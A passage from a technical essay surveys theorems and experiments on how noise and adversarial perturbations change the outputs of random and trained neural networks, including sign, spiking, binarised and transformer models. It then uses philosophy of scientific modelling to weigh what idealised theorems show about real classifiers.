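| Sum of all absolute changes ($\ell^1$) | $\sqrt{n}$ | $n$ |
| Euclidean distance ($\ell^2$) | 1 | $\sqrt{n}$ |
| Largest change to one entry ($\ell^\infty$) | $1/\sqrt{n}$ | 1 |

By every measure, the attacker has to change the input by at least about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of its size. For Euclidean distance, the attacks above show that a change of this order is also enough, so the guarantee and the attacks agree on how far away the boundary is. Whether that distance makes a network "robust" or "fragile" depends on what it is compared with. For an input of length 100, a distance of 0.8 is less than 1% of the input's length, which is alarming if the input is a photograph. But it is thousands of times the distance for a deep sign network, and no network that splits the sphere into equal halves can have a larger average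 distance. In 2018, De Palma and colleagues similarly noted that the number of bit flips needed grows with $n$ while the percentage falls.

The 2021 theorem also covers movement in a direction chosen without looking at the network. With 10,000 inputs and fully connected layers, its formula gives a 90% chance that an input of length 100 can move 6.1 in such a direction without meeting the boundary. An attacker who knows the gradient has to move the input more than 0.13 in 90% of random ReLU networks. At this 90% level, random networks therefore tolerate nearly 50 times as much movement in an arbitrary direction as in the worst one.

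The guarantee against all directions is much weaker at realistic sizes than its scaling suggests. With 10,000 inputs, the explicit bound cannot rule out that a single bit flip changes the label, and ruling this out with 90% confidence takes about 60 million inputs. De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that their constants are not sharp. They also attacked 200 random residual networks of each input size at ten random points, and the distances at which the attacks changed the label followed the predicted scaling from about 100 inputs upwards.

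They also attacked trained networks, which the theorem does not cover. On MNIST, training made little difference to the distance between real digits and the boundary. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the distance to roughly a third of its value in random networks. In their 2018 experiments with MNIST digits reduced to bits, training had moved the boundary away from the digits. The effect of training may therefore depend on the kind of input and the architecture as well as on the images. Daniely and Schacham tried a gradient attack on 1,000 digits of length 28, using trained networks with 2 to 8 layers, and usually found a point with a different label within a few units of the digit.

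### Whether the 2023 paper was first

Jonasson and colleagues describe their 2023 paper as, to their knowledge, "the first strictly rigorous contribution" to understanding why deep networks are not robust. This is wrong as a general statement, because Daniely and Schacham had published a rigorous theorem three years earlier, and the other three papers in the series followed by 2022. None of these four papers is among the fourteen references in the 2023 paper. All four study perturbations chosen with knowledge of the network and allow real inputs and ReLU, so they are closer to the failures of image classifiers than the 2023 model is.

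The claim is much easier to defend if it concerns only Boolean noise sensitivity. The four earlier papers contain little about random noise, and their theorems do not cover sign activations or depths that grow with the input. The nearest predecessor is probably the 2018 paper by De Palma and colleagues, which also considers random bit flips. But it relies on the infinite-width limit, and it reaches the opposite conclusion because it studies ReLU. Daniely and Schacham also claimed a "first result", but limited it to Euclidean distance and to large classes of networks and input distributions.

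Jonasson and colleagues list as an open problem whether an attacker who knows the weights can change the output by flipping very few input bits, and they say that none of their results address it. But their count of neighbours implies that one flip is typically enough in sufficiently deep networks with an odd final function, which nearly answers the question for those networks.

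## Random weights and trained weights

A deep random sign network gives nearly independent labels to any two inputs that are neither equal nor opposite. A network that labels inputs this way cannot have learned anything, because its labels for the training examples carry no information about new inputs. If a network labels 98% of test digits correctly, two test images of the same digit get the same label at least 96% of the time. So a network that classifies well either stopped giving nearly independent labels during training or never gave them.

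A network could in principle classify every clean digit correctly and still misclassify digits covered in random specks, so accuracy on clean digits alone doesn't show how it responds to noise. Measuring accuracy on specked digits as well gives a limit on how often the specks change the network's label. The label can change only if the network is wrong about the clean image or its specked copy, so a network with 2% error on clean digits and 5% on specked ones changes its label at most 7% of the time.

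There are also theoretical reasons to expect learning to favour stable functions. Li and Mossel prove that functions built in layers from non-linear functions of separate inputs are noise sensitive. They use this to derive lower bounds on the effort needed to learn such functions from imperfect labels, including with neural networks.

### Spiking networks before and after training

*Random Spiking Neural Networks Are Stable and Spectrally Simple* (Araya, Datres and Kutyniok, 2025) compares random and trained spiking networks, which are close to sign networks. A spiking neuron adds up its weighted inputs over time steps. When the running total exceeds a threshold $\theta$, the neuron outputs $+1$, called a spike, and subtracts $\theta$ from the total. Otherwise it outputs $-1$. With a single time step, this is a sign neuron with a fixed bias. The network predicts the class whose output neuron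 spikes most often.

Their main theorem covers random Gaussian weights and a fixed number of layers $L$. Suppose that two inputs of $n$ bits differ in a fraction $\nu$ of their positions, where $\nu$ is at most of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. With $\tau$ time steps and $k$ classes, the probability that the two inputs get different labels is, for large enough $n$, at most

$$C\,k\,\tau^4(1+\theta)\,\nu^{1/2^{2L+1}}(\log n)^{3/2} + (L-1)\,e^{-a\,\nu^{1/2^{2L-1}}\,n},$$

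where $C$ and $a$ are unspecified constants. The proof follows the same chain of disagreements as the one for sign networks, but it allows the disagreement to grow to about the fourth root of its previous value in each layer instead of the square root. The extra room absorbs the constants when $n$ is large. With $\nu$ of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, the bound goes to zero as $n$ grows, so wide spiking networks of fixed depth are stable, like sign networks of bounded depth.

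The bound is uninformative at the size of MNIST. The trained networks in the paper had 784 inputs, three layers, 100 time steps, ten classes and $\theta = 0.5$, and the strongest noise flipped 28 pixels on average. With these values, the factor containing $\nu$ is $28^{-1/128}$, or 0.97, and the other factors multiply to about $2.6 \times 10^{10}\,C$, so the bound exceeds 1 unless $C$ is below about $4 \times 10^{-11}$. Reducing the noise from 28 flipped pixels to one lowers the first term by less than 3%. If $C$ were 1, the input would need around $10^{3{,}900}$ bits for the first term to fall below 1.

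The evidence therefore has to come from experiments. Araya and colleagues trained their networks on MNIST until they reached 98% accuracy on the training images, using a substitute for the threshold's derivative. They perturbed each test image 100 times, flipping every component independently with a probability between $1/n$ and $1/\sqrt{n}$, and counted how often the label changed. For comparison, they ran the same test on ten random draws of the weights. Training made the networks considerably less sensitive on MNIST. It reduced sensitivity by less on CIFAR-10, where the network reached only 84.38% accuracy on the training images.

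Before training, these spiking networks probably amplified very small input differences less than sign networks do. In a random sign network with two hidden layers and a sign output, the map $g$ predicts that one flipped bit in 784 changes the output 20% of the time and that 28 flips change it 32% of the time. A spiking network receives the same input over 100 time steps. If a neuron's weighted sum $s$ lies between 0 and $\theta$, the neuron spikes in roughly a share $s/\theta$ of the steps, so its spike count rises gradually from 0 to 100 as $s$ increases, instead of in one jump. With $\theta = 0.5$, this applies to about 19% of the neurons in a random first layer. Spiking networks are therefore closer to the staircase activations of Blumenfeld and colleagues than to pure sign networks.

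These tests used only random perturbations, and Araya and colleagues leave other kinds, including attacks, to later work. The tests also used real images, and De Palma and colleagues had found that training moves the boundary away from real images but not from random strings. Lower sensitivity on digits does not imply lower sensitivity on uniformly random inputs, which the theorems average over.

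### Sensitivity and test error

Ordinary image networks that are less sensitive to noise tend to perform better on new images. In *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran added Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images and measured the variance of the resulting change in the network's output scores, before their conversion to probabilities. Across a range of trained convolutional networks, the logarithm of this variance had a correlation of 0.97 with the logarithm of the test loss.

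They explain the relation by splitting the test error into bias (the error of the average trained network) and variance (the variation between training runs). They treat the bias as negligible because large networks fit their training data almost perfectly. Under strong assumptions, the variance is proportional to the sensitivity $S$, so the test loss is proportional to $\sqrt{S}$.

Part of the correlation may reflect the scale of the outputs. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 10 makes $S$ 100 times larger and the loss on confidently misclassified images about 10 times larger. This produces the same square-root relation without changing any predicted label. Some of the plotted networks have very large initial weights, and their sensitivities span many orders of magnitude. In a narrower comparison of four standard designs with up to 87% accuracy, the correlation was 0.65, weaker but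 still substantial. Forouzesh and colleagues state that they measure average robustness, not robustness against attacks.

### Trained networks with sign activations

If the jump in the sign activation caused the same scrambling in trained networks as in random ones, trained networks with sign activations should be far more fragile than ordinary trained networks. Engineers build such networks to save memory and energy. In a binarised network, the weights and activations are all either $+1$ or $-1$.

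Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017), in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, found that binarised networks were more robust than full-precision networks against some attacks and about equal to them in the worst case. They warned that some of the apparent robustness is false, because many attacks follow the gradient and binarisation can obscure the useful gradient without moving the decision boundary farther from the inputs. This is called gradient masking. To avoid being misled by it, they included attacks that do not use the network's own gradient and tested binary models that do not mask their gradients artificially.

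Later findings conflict. According to the review in *ARBiBench* (2023), a benchmark for binarised networks, one group found low-precision networks more vulnerable than full-precision ones, especially above three bits, while another found binarised networks more resilient. A third attributed a false impression of robustness to vanishing gradients. Exact verification would avoid this problem because it searches for any successful perturbation within a limit without relying on gradients. *Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) does this for a ten-class MNIST network by turning the search into an optimisation problem over binary variables.

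The training method may matter more than the activation. *Towards adversarial robustness with 01 loss neural networks* (2020) found that attacks needed similar distortions to fool a binarised network and an ordinary one. A second kind of sign network, with real-valued weights and trained directly to reduce the number of errors, withstood larger distortions. The two sign networks also differed in their weights, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of training from that of the weights. None of these results shows the extreme fragility of a deep sign network with random weights.

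Elser and Lal (2026), in *Learning with Boolean threshold functions*, show how different the weights of a trained sign network can be. They train without gradients, by searching for weights that satisfy a set of constraints. One constraint is a margin, which requires every neuron's weighted sum to stay at least a distance $\mu$ from zero on all the training data. For a neuron with $m$ inputs and a weight vector of length $\sqrt{m}$, they set

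$$\mu = \sqrt{m/\sigma}.$$

A neuron that satisfies this margin is provably equivalent to one that depends on at most $\sigma$ of its inputs, provided that the training data contain every combination of values of the relevant inputs. With $\sigma = 3$, a neuron can copy one input, combine two with AND or OR, or take the majority of three. A neuron with a random Gaussian weight vector of the same length would violate the margin on about 44% of inputs.

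In one task, the data came from a random circuit with five layers of 32 bits, in which each node either copied a bit or took the majority of three. With 256 or more training examples, accuracy on new inputs climbed towards 100%. A network that has learned the circuit must respond to a flipped bit as the circuit does. A copy node always passes on a change in its input, and a majority node passes on a change in any one of its three inputs half the time, so each layer multiplies the expected number of changes by about 1.25. One flipped input bit therefore changes about 3 of the 32 output bits, compared with about 13 in a random dense sign network of the same size.

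Elser and Lal did not measure robustness, and their method favours sparse networks by design. Still, their networks keep the sign activation and Boolean inputs, lacking only the dense random weights, and small differences no longer grow rapidly.

### Transformers start from low sensitivity

Some architectures are insensitive before training. One measure of sensitivity is the probability that flipping a random bit of a random input changes the output. This probability is 1 for parity, $1/n$ for a dictator and of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ for majority. It is about 1/2 for a function drawn uniformly from all Boolean functions and for a deep random sign network.

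Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, measured the sensitivity of transformers and LSTMs, an older design that reads its input one symbol at a time. They mostly used strings of 20 bits. When they drew every weight uniformly between −10 and 10, most transformers had very low sensitivity, and the LSTMs' sensitivity was higher but still below 1/2. With the initial weights practitioners normally use, both had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was lower.

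They then trained both architectures on 1,000 random strings of 40 bits, with labels chosen by coin tosses. Sensitivity rose during training, but the transformers were still much less sensitive than the LSTMs when the networks had fitted nearly all the labels. Random labels contain no pattern that favors a stable function, so the difference must come from the architectures and how training acts on them. Sensitivity also rose during training on two collections of film reviews.

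Training lowered the sensitivity of the spiking networks and raised that of the transformers. Whether training raises or lowers sensitivity depends on how sensitive the architecture is with random weights and how much sensitivity is needed to fit the data.

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains the transformers' bias. An attention layer takes weighted averages over all $n$ positions, so changing one bit usually shifts the result by only about $1/n$. Layer normalisation can magnify this shift by dividing by a standard deviation close to zero, but only if the weights are tuned so that other contributions almost cancel. A small change to the weights spoils the cancellation.

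They turn this into a theorem about transformers with fixed weights, depth $L$ and width $d > 12L$, whose output $F(x)$ lies between −1 and 1. If $F'$ is the same transformer after a random change of length $\rho$ to its weights, then

$$\lim_{\rho\to 0}\,\liminf_{n\to\infty}\,E\big[(F'(x)-F(x))^2\big] \;\ge\; \liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac{s_n}{2n} - L\,e^{-\Omega(d)},$$

where $s_n$ is the average number of single-bit flips that change the output, if the output is Boolean. For parity, $s_n = n$, so even a tiny change to the weights alters the output substantially on long inputs. For majority, $s_n/n$ goes to zero and the theorem imposes no such penalty. Transformers that compute very sensitive functions exist, but they occupy isolated points that training is unlikely to find.

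Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, study individual strings instead of averages. They prove that, for large enough string length $N$, a random transformer with width $D$ and $L$ layers almost surely has at least $N^{(D-1)/(2L)-5}$ strings on which no single bit flip changes the output. In their experiments, the low sensitivity of random transformers persisted after training, and trained transformers learned majority but not parity.

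The theorem also rules out learning even the function "output the first bit", because flipping the first bit changes the output for every string. Yet transformers learn this function reliably at moderate lengths. Kövér and colleagues acknowledge that the result is asymptotic, so the strings may have to be long for it to apply. With two layers and width 256, the guaranteed number of strings exceeds the number of possible strings until $N$ reaches about 530.

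Trained language models also rely heavily on a small part of their input. Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, measured the influence of each token in 256-token passages. In GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma, between five and ten tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence, so together they had at least half. The first and last tokens had the most influence, but every token had some. *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* reports that transformers are less sensitive to random changes in single tokens than several other architectures, in both vision and language tasks.

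A function with low sensitivity can be the wrong one, and low sensitivity does not protect against attacks. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) describes transformers trained on noisy Boolean inputs. The function that predicts best from noisy inputs is often less sensitive than the true rule, and the transformers tend to learn that function instead. A function that depends on a few tokens resembles a dictator, a function whose output is set by a single input bit, so an attacker can target those tokens.

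### Fragility learned from the data

Trained networks are mostly stable under random noise but sensitive to chosen perturbations. One explanation is that this sensitivity comes from the data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) define a feature as any function of the input that returns a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does after an attacker has changed the input within some limit. Images may contain features that are useful but not robust, and training only for accuracy rewards a network for using them.

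To test this, they chose a random target class for each CIFAR-10 training image, altered the image slightly until a trained network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, almost all of the resulting images look mislabelled. A new network trained on them still classified 63% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Only the small alterations linked the images to their new labels, so the alterations must have contained patterns that also predict the class of unaltered photographs.

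An attack on one trained network often works on another because networks trained on similar data pick up the same non-robust patterns. Independent random networks cannot explain this transfer.

Two replies limit the claim. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed perturbations that fool a network but give a new network nothing useful to learn, so not every adversarial perturbation is a feature of the data. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that the non-robust patterns help networks trained on labels but are of little use to networks trained without labels. The patterns may therefore depend on how the networks learn as well as on the images.

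### Fragility produced by gradient training

Several theorems show that training can produce a fragile network even when a robust one exists. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer. When training continues after a network has fitted every example, the weights tend towards values that are, at least locally, as small as possible for a given margin on the training data. The paper proves that every network with this property is fragile when the training inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another.

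A linear classifier shows why. Suppose there are $m$ training inputs $x_i$ of length $\sqrt{d}$, all exactly perpendicular, with labels $y_i = \pm1$. The smallest weight vector $w$ for which $y_i\,w\cdot x_i \ge 1$ on every example is

$$w = \frac1d\sum_{i=1}^m y_i x_i.$$

The linear classifier's weight vector has length $\sqrt{m/d}$, so every training input is $\sqrt{d/m}$ from the boundary. With 10,000 dimensions and 100 examples, the inputs have length 100 and the boundary is only 10 away. The examples are 141 apart, so a classifier that copied the label of the nearest example would tolerate any change shorter than about 70. The linear classifier tolerates only smaller changes because it adds all the examples into one direction, and a small step against that direction changes the input's inner product with every example at once. Vardi and colleagues find the same scaling in the ReLU network,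 although a robust ReLU network exists for the same data.

Random noise lies mostly parallel to a flat boundary, so it would need a length of about 1,000, ten times that of the input, to cross this boundary. This contrast between random and chosen changes describes trained image classifiers much better than noise sensitivity does.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the argument to data that fall into clusters with nearly perpendicular centres. The trained network classifies new points correctly but is still fragile, so the fragility is not just a form of overfitting, at least in this setting.

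More recent results show that robustness depends on the activation function and the labels. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) proves that gradient training on this kind of clustered data reaches a robust network if ReLU is replaced with a polynomial version of it. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradient descent makes each hidden neuron respond to an average of several cluster centres. If the training labels identify the individual cluster instead of only the class, the network learns the clusters separately and becomes robust.

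These theorems also rely on idealisations. They cover a single hidden layer, and most of them describe training with infinitely small steps. They require the inputs or cluster centres to be nearly perpendicular, but two raw images are usually far from perpendicular because pixel brightness is never negative. Unlike the sign-network theorem, they don't cover deep networks, but they do include training, and they concern chosen perturbations. They are therefore closer to the failures that Szegedy and colleagues observed, although nobody has shown that the same mechanism operates in a deep image classifier.

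### What random weights can explain

Training starts from random weights, and their properties affect whether it can succeed at all. They can also help in choosing between architectures, since Forouzesh and colleagues found that sensitivity measured before training predicts which ones will have a lower test loss. These are better reasons to study random weights than the assumption that they resemble trained ones.

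Random weights can also serve as a prior, a probability distribution over functions before any data arrive. Let $P(f)$ be the probability that a random network computes the function $f$. Suppose one kept drawing random networks until one fitted all the training data $S$. The probability of ending up with $f$ would be

$$P(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)}$$

if $f$ fits the data and zero otherwise, where $P(S)$ is the probability that a random network fits $S$. Nobody trains networks this way, but Bhattamishra and colleagues cite experiments in which gradient training reached functions with roughly these probabilities. Kövér and colleagues also cite generalisation bounds that improve when a larger share of the possible weights computes the target function. If random networks favour stable functions, this argument gives a reason to expect trained networks to be stable too.

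When the prior is a deep random sign network, the same argument implies that training will let a network memorise its examples but learn nothing else. If a random network's label for a new input is independent of its labels for the training inputs, then keeping only the networks that fit the training data still leaves a 50–50 chance of either label for the new input.

At moderate depth the independence is only approximate. After eight hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, two inputs that differ in one bit still have an overlap of about 0.07, and weak correlations with thousands of training examples could add up to a useful prediction. Sign networks of limited depth may therefore still be able to learn, as binarised networks evidently do. But the closer a random sign network comes to the limit in the sensitivity theorem, the less it can behave like a network that classifies correctly.

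## What a theorem about an idealised model is evidence for

The main theorem that Jonasson and colleagues proved about deep random sign networks has the form "if a network has these properties, then small changes to its input scramble its output". Observations of image classifiers can neither confirm nor refute it. They can only show whether a particular classifier has the properties in the "if" part. The classifiers in use mostly lack these properties, since they have other activations and their weights come from training.

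A theorem's conclusion can hold for a network that doesn't meet its assumptions. For example, random ReLU networks lack the jump in activation that makes sign networks so sensitive, but moving the input a short distance along the gradient still changes the label they assign. So the theorem alone doesn't establish whether a practical classifier is fragile, or why. Using it as evidence requires a further argument connecting the model to practical networks. Biologists and economists face the same problem with their simple models, and the best accounts of such arguments come from their fields.

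### How a proof can change beliefs

The theorem still has some bearing on practice, because nobody knows every consequence of their assumptions, so a proof can teach us something. Each sign neuron is noise stable on its own, so someone could reasonably doubt that stacking such neurons makes the output unrelated to the original when one input bit in a thousand is flipped. The proof removes that doubt, so any explanation of fragility that relies on small changes growing from layer to layer deserves more credence than before.

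*Credible Worlds*, by the economist Sugden (2000), discusses a well-known case of learning from a demonstration like this, Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. The model has two kinds of coin on an 8-by-8 board with some squares empty. If fewer than a third of a coin's neighbours are of its own kind, it moves to the nearest empty square where at least a third would be. This rule allows every coin to have mostly neighbours of the other kind, but the coins nearly always end up sharply segregated. Schelling concluded that "certain mechanisms could work". The model shows that sharp segregation can arise without deliberate policy or a strong wish to live apart.

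Philosophers call this a how-possibly explanation because it describes a cause that could produce the effect. A how-actually explanation must also show that the cause is present and is what produces the effect.

The sensitivity theorem shows how a network could be fragile to random flips, but it probably does not show how image classifiers could fail as they do. Those classifiers label most images correctly and withstand most small changes, but fail under a few chosen ones. Very deep random sign networks do not behave like this, because they give nearly independent labels to almost any two inputs. Frei, Vardi and colleagues' theorem about gradient training comes closer to explaining these failures, because the networks it describes classify new points correctly but still fail under small chosen changes.

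### Results that survive a change of assumptions

Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, argued that no manageable model can maximise generality, realism and precision at once. Theorists who study sign networks give up realism. Levins wrote that people who make this choice hope small departures from realism will change their conclusions only slightly. This hope is badly wrong for the activation function, because sign networks and ReLU networks respond very differently to a single flipped bit.

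Levins's remedy was to study the same problem with several models that share a central assumption but simplify in different ways. If the models agree, he called the result a robust theorem, and wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". His example was the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to tolerate a broad range of conditions. He derived it from a model with two distinct environments, one with a continuous range of environments, and one that included genes.

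Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, turned the idea into a procedure and illustrated it with predators and prey. In the simplest model, the prey multiply at rate $r$, the predators die at rate $m$, and each unit of captured prey adds $b$ predators. The average number of predators divided by the average number of prey is then

$$\frac{rb}{m}.$$

A pesticide that kills both species lowers $r$ and raises $m$, so the ratio falls and the prey gain relative to their predators. The simplest model also implies that both populations oscillate for ever. If one adds a limit $K$ on the number of prey the environment can support, the endless oscillations disappear. With $a$ as the rate at which predators catch prey, the ratio becomes

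$$\frac{rb}{m} - \frac{r}{aK},$$

which a pesticide still lowers. The effect of the pesticide is robust, and the endless oscillation is an artefact of the simplest model.

Weisberg's procedure has four steps. The modeller finds a result that several models share, identifies the common structure that produces it, interprets the mathematics as a claim about real things, and looks for conditions under which the structure no longer produces the result. The outcome is a conditional claim that, other things being equal, the result follows if the common structure is present.

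Jonasson's theorem on bias terms fits this procedure well. Most individual networks are noise sensitive with or without biases, and both cases share the square-root growth of tiny differences. This growth comes from applying an activation with a jump to a sum of many independent terms, and it disappears with ReLU.

So the robust theorem is roughly that, other things being equal, a small change to an input makes the output nearly unrelated to the original one if the input passes through many wide layers of newly drawn random weights, each followed by an activation with a full-sized jump. "Other things being equal" has to exclude neurons whose weights are almost perfectly correlated, and some convolutional layers. Drawing new weights for every layer may also matter. Jonasson and colleagues report that two earlier studies of Boolean networks that reuse the same weights at every step both found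 the network's final state robust to small changes.

The exercise identifies the property that the theorem depends on. Most practical networks lack this property, which limits the theorem's use in practice.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober criticized Levins's method in 1993. As Weisberg presents their objection, agreement between models guarantees a true result only if at least one of the models is true. Levins himself had given an example of misleading agreement, in which two different sets of equations imply that a species with a higher growth rate $r$ has a smaller average population. They agree only because a high growth rate in both also speeds up the crash when the population exceeds its limit. Adding a term $-px$ for losses to outside predators makes the population in the simpler model settle at $K(1-p/r)$, which increases with $r$.

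The theorems with and without bias terms all assume sign activations, Gaussian weights and no training, and these shared assumptions could make them misleading in the same way. Their agreement is therefore good evidence about random sign networks but very little evidence about trained ReLU networks.

Levins replied to Orzack and Sober that observation still plays a part, both in choosing the central assumption and in later tests. The search for robust theorems, he wrote, shows "how much we can get away with not knowing". Weisberg concedes more to the critics. He holds that robustness analysis finds hypotheses but does not confirm them. Their support comes from earlier success in using the same mathematics to describe similar systems. The modeller must still show that the real system has the common structure and that nothing interferes with it.

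It is easier to tell whether a theorem applies to a neural network than to an ecosystem. An ecologist has to ask whether differential equations describe foxes and rabbits well, whereas the formula for a layer is exactly what the computer calculates, apart from rounding. One then only has to check the network's code and weights for the structure the theorem assumes.

### Arguing from a possible case

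Sugden thinks robustness checks alone cannot justify a conclusion about the real world, because they only support inferences from a few models to many models. Listing every assumption as a condition does not help either. Schelling's conclusion would then be that cities segregate if people live on checkerboards, come in two colours and follow his rule, which Sugden says "is not an empirical claim at all: it is a theorem".

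Sugden instead treats the model as one more case to reason from. Someone who has seen segregation in Baltimore, Philadelphia and Detroit will expect it in Cleveland, because the cities are similar. An imaginary city can support the same kind of inference if it is credible, meaning it could exist given what people know about how the world works. Sugden compares this to a realistic novel, whose invented characters behave as real people might.

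He applies the idea to George Akerlof's model of the used-car market. Sellers know the quality of their cars, but buyers know only the average. Quality, measured by what a car is worth to its owner, is spread evenly from zero up to some limit, and every car is worth one and a half times as much to a buyer. At a price $p$ within that range, owners offer only the cars that are worth less than $p$ to them, so the average car on sale is worth $p/2$ to its owner and $3p/4$ to a buyer. Buyers won't pay $p$ for something worth $3p/4$, and this is true at every price, so no cars are sold. No real market is this simple, but we can easily imagine people behaving this way.

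Sugden sets out the reasoning behind such an explanation as follows:

1. In the model, the cause F produces the regularity R.
2. F operates in the real world.
3. R occurs in the real world.
4. So there is reason to believe that F produces R in the real world.

In a random sign network with eight hidden layers, flipping one input bit in 1,000 changes the output 48% of the time. Here F is the growth of small differences from layer to layer, and R is the outcome that almost any kind of small change often alters the label. The model is more than credible in Sugden's sense, since anyone can build such a network in a few lines of code. But trained image classifiers usually keep their labels under small random noise, so step 3 fails.

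Step 3 holds if R is weakened to "some small chosen change alters the label", which is true of trained classifiers. But the weaker R has many possible causes, including a nearly linear response to the input and training on features that are predictive but easy to alter. Observing it is therefore weak evidence for any one cause, and step 2 still lacks support.

Sugden notes that Schelling's model matches the world in a second way, since in both the boundaries between groups move over time while the segregation persists. A comparable second test for neural networks is whether an attack designed for one network also works on another. It often does for trained networks, but an attack designed for one random sign network has no special effect on another drawn independently, so the model fails this test too.

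The main weakness of Sugden's account is its loose standard of credibility. He admits he can offer only a few criteria, chiefly that the assumptions fit together and fit what people know about causes. Arguments from similarity also fail when the cases differ in something known to matter, and the idealised and practical networks differ in activation and training, which are both known to matter. In a later paper, Sugden regretted calling Schelling's and Akerlof's strategies clearly realist. He still defended credible worlds but accepted that many modellers see their work as conceptual exploration, the study of a model's internal properties without any claim about the world. Most of what Jonasson and colleagues say about their aims fits that description.

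### Rigour that depends on the details

In *The vanity of rigour in economics*, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright (2007) defends one kind of unrealistic assumption by comparing it to Galileo's experiments, in which he rolled balls down a plane made as smooth as possible. Real slopes are rough, but removing friction is a sensible way to study the other influences on a ball's motion. She argues that other unrealistic assumptions can be totally misleading, and that economists may find them hard to avoid.

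Leaving out bias terms turned out to be a harmless simplification, because the sensitivity did not depend on it. Replacing ReLU with the sign activation, however, adds a jump that ReLU does not have, and this jump produces the sensitivity.

*The limits of causal order, from economics to physics* (Cartwright, 2002) shows how much a rigorous result can depend on a model's extra assumptions. It examines an economic model by Christopher Pissarides in which workers lose skills while unemployed, employers therefore create fewer jobs, and unemployment persists. The derivation assumes that there are two overlapping generations, that each spends two periods in the job market, that everyone is briefly out of work at the end of each period, and that a fixed bargaining rule sets wages. These details make the number of jobs depend on the product of this period's and last period's chances of finding work,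 and the persistence comes from that product. Cartwright objects that even a modest conclusion needs such finely tuned details.

The theorem that some convolutional sign networks are noise stable at every depth also depends on details of the architecture. For majorities of three adjacent bits, the proof relies on pairs of equal neighbours surviving every layer. This fails with filter weights of 1, 1 and −1, because the two equal bits cancel in the neuron centred on the left bit of the pair, which then outputs the bit to their left. Changing the stride from 1 to 2 destroys the stability itself. The theorem is therefore not evidence that convolution protects image classifiers from noise.

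Cartwright also argues that regularities depend on a stable arrangement of parts, which she calls a nomological machine. Suppose someone drops six balls into a bucket and asks how likely it is that another bucket, ten feet away, will rise by six inches. The question makes no sense unless some mechanism connects the buckets. She applies the point to studies of whether social spending improves welfare in poor countries. There she sides with Amartya Sen, who described different causal structures in Sri Lanka, South Korea and Taiwan, over economists who fitted a single equation to all developing countries. Similarly, the question "Does depth make networks sensitive to noise?" has no answer until one specifies the activation, the connections and the weights.

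Even when a model is completely specified, readers can draw different lessons from it. In *Models: Parables v Fables* (2010), Cartwright observes that a fable usually comes with its moral attached, while most parables need an interpretation from outside. She thinks models are more like parables. Readers could take the sensitivity theorem to mean that deep networks are fragile, that depth amplifies small differences, or that jumps repeated over many layers amplify small differences. The proof is compatible with all three readings, but the results on ReLU rule out the first two as general lessons. Cartwright recognises that modellers vary their assumptions to address this problem, but she finds the final inference to real situations "dicey" and the usual range of variation too small.

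Her warning can be taken too far, because a proof may need a detail that the effect does not. The symmetry between opposite inputs, which the 2023 proofs used repeatedly, turned out to be such a detail, and the enormous widths in the theorem on correlated weights probably are too. If a proof depends on an unrealistic detail, that is a reason to test whether the effect also depends on it. Such tests are easy for neural networks, where one can change a single assumption and run the network again, but nearly impossible for whole economies.

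### A worked example with probabilities

Probabilities can show how a proof and an observation should each change a belief. Let $A$ be the hypothesis that trained image classifiers are fragile mainly because small changes grow from layer to layer, as they do in random sign networks. The numbers below are illustrative.

Suppose that someone who has not seen the theorem gives $A$ a probability of 15%, and gives a probability of 50% to the claim that such growth can happen at all. If the growth were impossible, $A$ would be false. Learning that it is possible therefore raises the probability of $A$ to

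$$\frac{0.15}{0.50} = 0.30.$$

Now let $E$ be the observation that random noise up to twice as long as a successful attack almost never changes a trained classifier's label, as Sutton and colleagues found. If $A$ were true, this would be surprising, because in a random sign network the growth starts from almost any small difference. So let $E$ have a probability of 5% if $A$ is true and 70% if it is false. Bayes' rule then gives

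$$P(A \mid E) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.30}{0.05 \times 0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.70} \approx 0.03.$$

The proof doubled the probability of the hypothesis, and the observation then cut it to a tenth of that. The size of the cut depends on how much better the rival explanations predict the observation, and with these numbers they predict it 14 times better.

Someone who favours $A$ could answer that training might protect ordinary images from the growth, which would make the observation less surprising. If $E$ has a probability of 30% when $A$ is true, the final probability is 16%, about the same as before the theorem.

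One could also revise the hypothesis to say that differences grow only in a few special directions, which an attacker can find and random noise mostly misses. This version predicts the observation well. But the mechanism in the theorem is different, because in a deep random sign network about half of all single-bit flips change the output. The proof therefore gives the revised hypothesis little support, and it needs separate evidence. One test would be to perturb a trained network's inputs with an attack and with random noise of equal length, and measure how fast each difference grows from layer to layer.

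Noise tests on networks trained on the same images by similar methods are not independent evidence, because such networks are likely to behave alike. A second test therefore adds much less than the first.

### How much deep learning theory can explain

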